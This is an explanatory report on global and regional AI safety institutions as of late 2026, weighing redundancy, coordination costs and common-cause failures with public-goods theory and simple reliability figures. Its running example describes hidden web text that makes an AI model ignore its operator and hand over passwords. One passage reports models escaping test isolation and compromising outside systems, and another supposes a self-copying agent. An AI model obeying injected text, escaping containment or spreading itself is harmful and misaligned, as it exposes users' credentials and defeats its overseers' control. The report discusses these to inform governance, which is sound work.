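# Global and regional institutions for AI safety: redundancy, coordination and resilience

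## The question and the AI safety bodies that exist in late 2026

Global and regional institutions for AI safety are public bodies through which groups of states test advanced AI systems, warn one another of dangers, agree on standards or enforce rules. Most are very new. The United Nations held its first general meeting on the governance of AI in July 2026, and the European Union gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models a month later. No global AI safety regulator exists as of December 2026, though presidents, scientists and the UN Secretary-General asked for some kind of new international oversight in the autumn.

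Those requests raise the question of whether regional bodies should work beside a global body, if one is created. Regional bodies might catch what the global body misses, and keep working if it collapses or loses a powerful member. They might also repeat its work, contradict it in public and slow everyone down while officials consult each other. AI bodies have almost no record to judge this by. Global and regional institutions have shared the fields of health, finance and technical standards for decades, but lessons from an epidemic or a currency crisis may not apply to software that a developer can change overnight.

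### One fault and two bodies that could act on it

Suppose a researcher finds that a few lines of hidden text on a web page can make a popular AI model ignore its operator's instructions. Agents built on the model (programs that use it to carry out tasks on computers) will then hand over any passwords they hold. Banks, hospitals and ministries in a hundred countries use the model. The researcher tells the developer, who thinks the fault is minor.

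In this invented case, two institutions could step in. One is a *global body*, which is open to states from every region, whether or not all of them have joined. The other is a *regional body*, which admits only members from one part of the world. Either could ask an *AI safety institute* to reproduce the fault. Such an institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate.

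If both bodies can test the model and publish a warning, the arrangement has *redundancy* for those two tasks. More than one body can do each task, so it still gets done if one body fails. If the global body is in a budget crisis that week, for example, the regional one can still warn the hospitals. People want redundancy for the sake of *resilience*, the ability of the whole arrangement to keep doing its tasks, or resume them soon, after a shock or the loss of a member.

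A lot of redundancy can add very little resilience. If two safety bodies depend on the same laboratory, or on access granted by the same developer, a single refusal can stop both investigations. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or shared weakness disables several bodies at once. It is a real concern for AI because any safety body, wherever it is based, is likely to need the cooperation of firms and governments in the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI, in its first report, put the United States' share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75%, and China's at 15%.

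Two bodies also have to work with each other. Staff must compare test results that used different methods, lawyers must check what they may share, warnings are delayed until a second person signs them, and each body may wrongly assume that the other has already called the hospitals. The *coordination cost* is the money, staff time, delay and error that arise because several bodies must act together. A *coordination channel* may reduce this cost. It is a set route for exchanging warnings, evidence or decisions between bodies, with rules on who tells whom, what and when. Personal contacts between officials do not count.

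States could agree in advance on two kinds of rule that would help during an incident. A *lead rule* sets which body decides or speaks first in a given case, and a *takeover rule* sets who performs a task when the responsible body cannot. Having only a lead rule can be worse than having no rules, if everyone waits for a lead body that has stopped working.

The developer would like the fault to be judged minor. If the regional body wants the model off the market and the global body wants only a footnote in the user manual, the developer will cite the global body. Choosing whichever overlapping institution is most likely to give the answer one wants is called *forum shopping*, and governments do it as well as firms. It becomes possible in a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping international institutions on one subject with no single authority above them. AI already has a regime complex, and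 the faulty model is a reasonable test of what its institutions can do.

### The bodies open to every state

The UN has two such bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel collects evidence in annual reports and shorter thematic briefs. The co-chairs presented the first report in July 2026 and left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. After our imagined fault, the panel could explain to every government what sort of weakness it is and how common it has become, which would be useful some months later.

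Governments discuss such evidence at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI in which all 193 UN member states sat at the same table. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from only 163 countries, among more than 3,000 participants. Probably every state could attend and about thirty did not. Even so, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in international discussions of AI, according to a later count by Guterres reported in UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

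In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping poorer countries build and manage AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. This matters for anyone who hopes the Dialogue will grow into a safety body, since governments would have to pay for it. The two-day meeting produced a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. A second session will be held in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has so far provided for no session after that.

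The third institution more closely resembles an international organisation. On 16 July 2026, in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more states that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. Other countries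 are invited to join, so WAICO is a global body in the sense above, even though the United States is not a member.

China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 6 November, making China the first of the 38 signatories to ratify it. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the decision. On 10 November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation was still preparing to become operational, with a focus on practical partnerships and capacity-building in the Global South. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its objectives, which include wider access to AI technologies and services and the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. None of these published aims amounts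 to testing a particular model or ordering its developer to do anything.

### The selective network

If the researcher in the example wanted somebody to reproduce the fault by Friday, an AI safety institute would be the best place to ask. The institutes have an international network, founded in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The Network fits neither of the two definitions. It is not regional, because its members come from several continents, and it is not global, because a state cannot join just by choosing to.

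Members compare methods and run joint tests, in which several institutes test the same model on the same tasks. The Network itself cannot demand access to a model, so it relies on its members, who mostly get access by consent. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. A presidential order of June 2026 adds a voluntary scheme under which developers give the US government up to 30 days of access before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, it is unclear whether that scheme will connect to the institute's evaluations or run parallel to them. The public body most likely to have examined the faulty model in advance is therefore a national one, working with the developer's permission. Its promises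 to the developer determine what it may tell the other members.

The Network and the UN do not yet have a settled channel between them. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the safety session in Geneva, proposes one in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She would link the institutes' work to the UN scientific panel, so that a wider group of countries helps decide what evaluators measure and how. In September Guterres invited experts from safety institutes and AI laboratories to contribute to the panel's work, but such an invitation does not establish who must tell whom, or when.

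The AI summits that governments have held since 2023 do not fill the gap, since they provide no contact point for reporting a dangerous fault. They have hosts through 2028, but Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, find that they still rely on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat.

### The regional body with legal force

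The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only multi-state body that could compel the developer to act. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through the Office since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or the source code. The Office can use this power if the documents and information are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it is investigating a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability,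 or withdraw it from the European market. If the provider refuses access or ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office would probably also hear of the fault early, at least if it had caused harm, because Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to it without undue delay. This legal duty creates a coordination channel between companies and a regional body.

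The arrangement is less reassuring for people outside Europe. An order to restrict a model applies to the EU market, and a bank in Nairobi benefits only if the developer decides to repair the model everywhere. Developers may well do that, since maintaining a safe version for Europe and a faulty one for the rest of the world makes little business sense, but the Act cannot make them. Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information, including what the Office learns, with regulators in non-EU countries with which it has a confidentiality arrangement, but does not require it to. Because the article refers to the authorities of countries, it is unclear whether a future global body could receive this information. Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

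### Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Gulf

Outside Europe, regional AI policy consists mostly of documents. The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed on the Montevideo Declaration and a road map in October 2024, and the Caribbean has had a policy road map, drawn up with UNESCO, since 2021. These texts set priorities and encourage cooperation. None of them created a regional office with the staff to test a frontier model or the authority to restrict one. In the Gulf the visible activity is by single states: Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates both joined the Finnish-Norwegian call of September. (Southeast Asia is somewhat further along, with an ASEAN AI Safety Network.)

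Some working capacity exists beneath the strategies. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) summarises a speech in which Guterres said that a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building comprises 27 centres of excellence across five regions. Training officials and researchers is a precondition for a regional safety body, and a centre that does it might later grow into one, but it could not investigate the password fault now. The shortage extends beyond AI. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the World Bank's World Development Report that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited (reported in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). With so few teams, a ministry in a low-income country could receive a warning promptly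 and have nobody to act on it.

States that cannot each afford a laboratory could share one through a regional body. But if a region has hardly any specialists, a new regional office will recruit them away from the national teams, and the region may add a second body without adding a second source of expertise.

| Body | Members | Tasks | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Annual reports and thematic briefs on the evidence | None |
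| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN member states; 163 countries sent delegations in July 2026 | Discussion among governments and others; a co-chairs' summary | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members; China the first to ratify | Cooperation, access to AI, capacity-building, promotion of safe AI; not yet operational | No power over developers among its published aims |
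| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members; the United Kingdom coordinates | Common test methods and joint tests | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, acting for 27 states | Supervises general-purpose models, receives incident reports, evaluates models | Can demand information and access; the Commission can require risk reduction or withdrawal in the EU, and impose fines |

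No body in the table is a global AI safety regulator, because those with worldwide membership cannot give orders to developers and the only one with that power covers a single market.

### What governments and scientists asked for in the autumn of 2026

Four initiatives between September and November tried to change this, and they do not ask for the same thing.

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published the first on 21 September. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions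 have access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The text thus gives work to both regional and global bodies, but it does not specify which would investigate a fault or which would announce it.

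Stubb prefers a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In remarks reported in InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he explained that he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. The article refers to 22 countries, but 22 is the number of leaders who signed. Two were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. By late November, Gill counted 32 states and the Commission.

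The absentees at the launch matter more than the number of signatories. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and nor had Italy or Poland. The head of the EU's executive had therefore endorsed a text that the leaders of three large EU states had not, so a regional body's signature may not reflect the position of its region. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in July that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but in September he signed the call to explore a different institution. Hedging in this way is sensible for a middle-sized state, and it is also how a regime complex grows and governments gain a choice of forums.

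On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made a narrower and more technical request in an open letter. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep an eventually public registry of significant security incidents. They also want such models to start out air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) and under independent oversight. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays Reuters, adds that the signatories consider voluntary commitments by companies insufficient. The letter followed several incidents in which models had escaped badly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems.

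Four days earlier Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. If she is right, Europe at least has little need for what the scientists propose. Her claim looks weakest for accidents during testing, the kind that prompted the letter, because Article 2 of the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption may be narrower than it sounds, since the Commission reads the duties on the most capable models as covering their whole life cycle, including development. But it is unclear how far a European law applies to a model that a company in California is testing and has not yet offered to anyone in Europe, even though an agent that breaks out of such a test can reach European computers.

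French president Emmanuel Macron convened the third initiative on 9 November, a meeting of about fifty participants, in Paris and by video, that ended with the Paris Call for AI security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Governments, developers and researchers committed to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models, drawing on the work of the International Network, and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. They also promised stronger early warning and reporting of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers also promised to have ways to interrupt their models.

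For the faulty model this would be real progress, because a second body could read the first one's results instead of repeating the tests. But it depends on follow-through, and the French communiqué contains neither a timetable nor sanctions, as Libnanews (2026) observes. The European Union also had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, so the participants worked out a common approach to evaluation without the one regional body that can enforce an evaluation. In a video message two weeks later, Macron put the signatories at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that acceptance of the Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. Only national governments and the EU could impose such a condition.

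He sent that message to the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November. There Guterres gave member states a year to agree on a common framework for managing the risks of AI. He said it should include every country, rest on principles and be backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. His joint call with the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, was milder. It asked states to *begin discussions* on a framework that would include coordinated approaches to testing, minimum requirements for transparency and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. Before the summit, Gill described the framework as a structure within which countries can build their own safety infrastructure, and stressed that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres said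 that he was not assuming one model for all.

The participants' most concrete regional proposal was for governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Such a pool could serve a regional testing laboratory, but nobody has yet paid for such a pool. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no firm funding in the summit's final declaration, and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the request passes to his successor, with a deadline in November 2027. The Dialogue's second session falls about halfway to that deadline.

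## Which safety tasks need one body and which gain from several

Governments that take up Guterres's request for a common framework will have to divide the work, and a second body helps far more with some tasks than with others. In the invented example, hidden text makes an AI model hand over passwords. If one laboratory finds this fault and publishes the result, every bank in the world can protect itself, and a second laboratory that searches in a different way makes the discovery more likely. Every hospital and ministry must also stop using the faulty version. If thieves can get in through one region and reach the others from there, ten regional bodies that manage this do not make up for an eleventh that does nothing.

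Governments and scientists want AI safety bodies to do at least six things: assess the science, test models, set standards, collect incident reports, respond to emergencies, and verify that states and companies keep their commitments. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new bodies under seven institutional models, from scientific consensus-building to emergency response. It leaves open whether one institution should combine several of these models.

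### How separate efforts add up

A public good is something that benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it. A published warning is an example. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good is simply the sum of what the contributors put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If *x* is the effort of each body and *X* is the protection that everybody ends up with, the rules are:

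- Sum of efforts: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *X* = the smallest *x*
- Best effort (Hirshleifer's "best shot"): *X* = the largest *x*

Suppose three bodies supply 9, 5 and 1 units of effort. The world gets 15 units of protection under the sum rule, 9 under best effort and 1 under weakest link. If a donor offers three more units, the sum rises to 18 whichever body receives them. Giving them to the strongest body raises protection to 12 under best effort but leaves it at 1 under weakest link. Giving them to the weakest body raises protection to 4 under weakest link but leaves it at 9 under best effort.

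*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applies similar categories to global problems. One capable country can deflect an asteroid for everybody, the climate depends on all countries' combined emissions, and polio can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. Smallpox shows how little a global body can do about a weak link. According to *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006), eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's civil war, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had neither the means nor the authority to intervene in that war.

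Barrett treats coordination and global standards as a separate category, with international time as one example. Such tasks need a single answer, and setting a severity scale for AI incidents is one of them. If the global body rates the password fault 3 out of 5 and the regional body rates it "moderate" on its own scale, a ministry that receives both ratings has to guess how they compare. Several bodies can help draft a scale, as long as they all adopt the same one.

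The rules also affect how much work gets done. Hirshleifer showed that contributions fall short of the ideal amount least under the weakest-link rule, more under the sum rule, and most under best effort. Under weakest link, nobody gains by slacking, because the slacker suffers the poor result too. Under best effort, one success serves everyone, so each contributor can wait for somebody else to supply it. The tasks that gain most from having several bodies are therefore also the ones that each body is most tempted to leave to the others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) predicts that AI safety research will be underfunded for a similar reason, and proposes a jointly financed international project.

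In the laboratory experiments reported in *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989), subjects who moved one after another behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules. When they had to choose simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the ideal. Safety bodies may likewise do better if they can see what the others are doing. But the reassuring result for weakest links assumes that the weakest member could do better if it wanted to. Low-income countries often cannot, because they have so few incident response teams.

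Neither economist had AI in mind, so the sorting below is open to argument, most of all in the four rows marked doubtful.

| Task | Kind of good | Reason | What a second body adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Best effort (doubtful) | One sound report can inform every government | A check on the first report while the science is unsettled |
| Testing models | Best effort for finding a fault, sum of efforts for covering languages and uses (doubtful) | One discovery serves all, but no tester covers everything | A lot, if it tests differently |
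| Setting standards | Single answer | Results are comparable only if testers measure the same thing | Ideas and trials before adoption, confusion after it |
| Reporting incidents | Sum of efforts for collecting reports, single answer for the severity scale | Each report completes the picture, if all use one scale | Reports from places that the first body does not reach |
| Emergency response | Best effort for the warning, weakest link for containment (doubtful) | One warning can reach everybody; one neglected region can keep the danger alive | A spare source of warnings; for containment, help only where it can act in the failing region |
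| Verifying commitments | Weakest link (doubtful) | One developer outside inspection can undo a limit that the rest respect | Little, unless it can inspect where the first cannot |

It is unclear whether scientific assessment needs one body or gains from several, because a single report can come too early. Critics cited in the Institute for Law & AI's review point out that almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the UN's climate panel, and that researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need. With evidence this thin, a second assessment would show governments where experts disagree. But once negotiators need a common starting point, having two reports lets any delegation quote one against the other.

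The value of having several testing bodies depends on how much a test relies on local knowledge. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, observes that a researcher in Nairobi may spot risks involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. Testers in either place could probably detect a dangerous skill such as breaking into computers. Regional testers therefore add most when testing how people use a model and least when testing its raw capabilities, where expensive access and equipment matter more.

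Containment is a weakest-link task only if a failure at one site can spread to others. If passwords stolen from one hospital give no access to any other, each repaired hospital adds to overall safety and the sum rule fits better. An AI agent that copies itself from machine to machine would make containment a weakest-link task. Commitments differ in the same way. A promise to publish test results still has some value if one company breaks it, but a single breach could defeat a ban on building a certain kind of system.

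### Six considerations from older institutions

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for guidance in the history of trade, environmental and other institutions. They define centralisation as the degree to which the oversight or coordination of a set of AI issues is placed under one global institution.

One argument for a single body is that it can have more political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no such central body, and this has had some perverse results. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, although hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. States took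 decades to correct this through the protocol's Kigali Amendment.

Efficiency and participation are also reasons to prefer one body to several. Governments must pay for travel, reports and secretariats many times over under hundreds of environmental agreements, some of them overlapping. This is hardest on poorer states and civil-society groups. Separate AI bodies would also have to compete for the same few machine-learning specialists.

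A central body can be slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties, though it also covered services and intellectual property, so the comparison exaggerates the slowdown. Once created, a central institution may fail to adapt. The International Labour Organization struggled with this in the 1990s. A central institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues cite the accusations of undue corporate influence on the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic. They concede that powerful interests can also capture a scattered system, because such interests can afford to send people to every meeting.

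The trade-off between breadth and depth is another argument for decentralisation. A treaty can rarely have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators limited the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. *Game theory* (2013), a commentary in *Nature Climate Change*, summarises theorists' expectation that self-enforcing treaties will either attract few states or require little of many.

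Forum shopping can serve powerful states or campaigners. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. Campaigners against landmines also changed forums when UN weapons talks stalled, and won a ban in the Ottawa Treaty.

Policy coordination also depends on institutional design. A single institution can prevent conflicting mandates, but separate ones sometimes converge without a central authority directing them. The postwar tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral trade deals merged into the WTO, though this took decades.

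Cihon and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate each point, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. They also considered AI governance in general, whereas the weight of each consideration depends on the task. Eight years of negotiation would be tolerable for a verification treaty but far too long for an emergency procedure. Political power matters a great deal for verification but hardly at all for finding a fault in a model.

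One of their arguments bears directly on resilience. For a decentralised system to fail as badly as a central institution can, they write, all its component institutions would have to break, or fail to innovate, at once. This is right for best-effort tasks. If ten of eleven laboratories miss the password fault, the eleventh can still publish it. (A common-cause failure, such as a developer's refusal of access, could still stop all eleven.)

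The argument is wrong for weakest-link tasks. If each of eleven regional bodies has to contain a spreading fault in its own region, a single failure is enough for containment to fail, and each additional region adds another possible point of failure. Tasks that need a single answer can fail even when every body works perfectly, for example when two of them publish rival severity scales. Under the sum rule, losing a body removes only its share of the work.

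Redundancy therefore depends on whether the bodies' territories overlap. Eleven bodies that each cover a separate region provide no redundancy. A global body would provide it if a takeover rule let it step in for a regional body that had collapsed. For weakest-link tasks, this is the most valuable thing a second body can do.

### Networks or a single authority

Komaitis, replying to the Finnish-Norwegian call, considers its demands for testing and independent evaluation essential but doubts the need for a new global institution, because the internet grew up without one. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate internet numbers, and ICANN coordinates critical identifiers such as domain names. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, response teams multiplied across networks and countries, and from 1990 a forum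 called FIRST connected them. Komaitis would build AI evaluation centres in many countries and link them through common standards, accreditation and secure sharing.

Most of these internet bodies divide the work, however, so ICANN is not a backup for the Engineering Task Force. The response teams are the real example of redundancy, but they had an advantage over AI testers, because in 1988 the administrator of an infected machine could disconnect it and clean it up. AI testers usually need the developer to repair a faulty model, unless the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Komaitis himself grants that AI has "a far more concentrated architecture" than the internet.

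In the Brookings Institution's *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a distributed network offers redundancy and resilience, and that duplicated efforts serve as natural experiments, some of which will fail. This is a good argument for trying out rival test methods but a bad one for containment, where a failed experiment is itself the accident. The comparison with data traffic is also limited, because any path through the internet delivers the same message, while two safety bodies can reach different verdicts on the same model, which invites forum shopping.

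Kerry and colleagues count redundancy as a strength, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists it among the drawbacks of a regime complex, along with incoherence and gaps. Both can be right, because duplicate tests are useful but duplicate scales are not. Carnegie still considers a regime complex suitable for AI, because different institutions can work on different problems, membership can vary with the issue, and work can start before anybody ratifies a treaty. However, if no institution claims a task, nobody has to do it. Carnegie proposes that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset, but a single institution was unrealistic because countries lacked agreement, and shared principles require some of that agreement too. Carnegie gives cyberspace as a warning example, where discord among the major powers led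 to extreme fragmentation.

Much of this thinking draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's idea of *polycentric governance*, in which many centres make decisions at different scales and none commands the rest. Its supporters, as Cihon and colleagues summarise them, expect initiatives to take effect sooner, try out more policies and learn from one another. The trade regime is an awkward precedent because it took decades to organise itself, while AI systems change within months. In research on shared resources, *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages* (Berkes, 2002) concludes that neither local nor higher-level management works well by itself. In the Task Force's volume, Björn Hettne and Fredrik Söderbaum find regional cooperation most effective for regional public goods. For global ones, they think it helps in sharing lessons and developing common approaches.

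Advocates of a single authority include OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023, and Guterres, who supported the idea. Their case is strongest for verification, because a patchwork of regional inspectors leaves some developers uninspected, and those developers matter most if a single breach is dangerous.

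Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers such an authority unlikely for now because the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. UN bodies that work by consensus also tend to settle on the weakest terms all members will accept. Regional bodies face the same objection, since an inspector from the African Union or ASEAN has no more right to enter a laboratory in California or Hangzhou than one from the UN. Verification needs the consent of Washington and Beijing under either design, but testing and warning can begin without a treaty.

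### A model of local and global punishment

The most precise argument for many institutions comes from a mathematical model in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013), designed with climate agreements in mind. In the model, 100 players meet in random groups of four, and each player starts with 1 unit of wealth. Cooperators pay 0.1 towards the group's target. Punishers pay the same, plus a tax of 0.03 for an institution that fines defectors, who contribute nothing. If at least three of the four contribute, everyone keeps their remaining wealth. Otherwise, all four lose it with probability *r*, the players' perceived risk of disaster.

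A local institution forms when at least one of a group's four members is a punisher, and it fines each defector in that group 0.3. A global institution forms when at least 25 of the 100 players are punishers, and it fines every defector in the population. Players tend to copy others who did better than they did, and occasionally switch strategy at random.

With a perceived risk of 0.2, groups reached their target 56.6% of the time under local institutions and 0.05% of the time under a global one. The payoffs explain the gap. In a successful group, a cooperator ends up with 0.90, a punisher with 0.87 after paying a tax, and a defector with 1.00, or 0.70 if fined. Once a global institution has driven out the defectors, it seems useless, and players copy the cooperators to avoid the tax. When the number of punishers falls below 25, fines stop everywhere at once and defectors return. Local institutions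 also collapse, but at different times.

At a perceived risk of 0.5, the difference nearly disappears, with 97.6% for local institutions and 95.3% for a global one. If governments come to fear AI as much as these players fear disaster, then under this model they have little reason to prefer either design.

Later versions produced similar results. In *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) again found local schemes more effective than global ones. At a risk of 0.2, local institutions that reward contributors instead of fining defectors raised success from 56.6% to 99.87%. In *Cooperation Dynamics of Polycentric Climate Governance*, Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2015) added rich and poor players and found that several institutions still did better than one.

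Even so, the result carries over poorly to AI. In the model, a single willing player can set up a local institution, and random mixing brings defectors within its reach. Few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and most are based in two countries, so most regional bodies have no such company to fine. The EU AI Office is an exception because these companies want to sell in the EU. The model also uses groups of four, which are much smaller than the African Union or the EU, and the modellers stress that larger groups find it harder to cooperate.

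In the model, each group faces disaster separately, so members of a successful group keep their wealth even if every other group fails. A success rate of 56.6% is respectable under those conditions, but the same rate could mean failure for everyone if an AI system can spread from one region to the next. The players also have either local institutions or a global one, never both, so the model cannot show what a regional body would add to an existing global one.

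## How much reliability a second body adds

For tasks in which one success is enough, such as finding the password fault, adding a regional body to a global one could reduce the chance of failure. Suppose both bodies test the same dangerous models and each misses the danger in 20% of them. If their misses are independent, the regional body also misses 20% of the cases that the global body missed, so both miss the danger in 4% of the models. In general, two independent bodies that each miss a danger with probability *p* both miss it with probability *p*².

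A second body of the same quality cuts the share of missed dangers by 16 percentage points, from 20% to 4%. A third cuts it by only another 3.2 points, to 0.8%. Even a regional backup that misses half of all dangers cuts the share from 20% to 10%, which is encouraging for regions with few specialists. These figures all assume that the bodies fail independently.

### Failures with a common cause

Suppose that a share *b* of each body's misses has a common cause, for example a developer that turns both bodies away. These misses hit both bodies together, with probability *b·p*. Each body also misses dangers for reasons of its own, with probability (1 − *b*)·*p*, and these separate misses coincide only by chance. The joint miss rate is therefore:

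*b·p* + ((1 − *b*)·*p*)²

With *p* = 20% and *b* = 0.5, the first term is 10% and the second is 1%, so both bodies miss 11% of dangers. The second body gains 9 points instead of 16. (Nuclear engineers call this way of splitting failures the beta-factor model. It is slightly rough, and an exact treatment gives 11.1%.)

| Share of misses with a common cause (*b*) | Joint misses, two bodies | Joint misses, three bodies |
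|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 7.25% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 10.1% |
| 0.75 | 15.25% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The joint miss rate cannot fall below *b·p*, however many bodies governments create. At *b* = 0.5, adding a third body lowers it by less than one percentage point, while halving the common causes lowers it by almost four. A body that misses half of all dangers but fails independently of the first is also a slightly better backup than a good body that shares half its failures with the first (a joint miss rate of 10% versus 11%).

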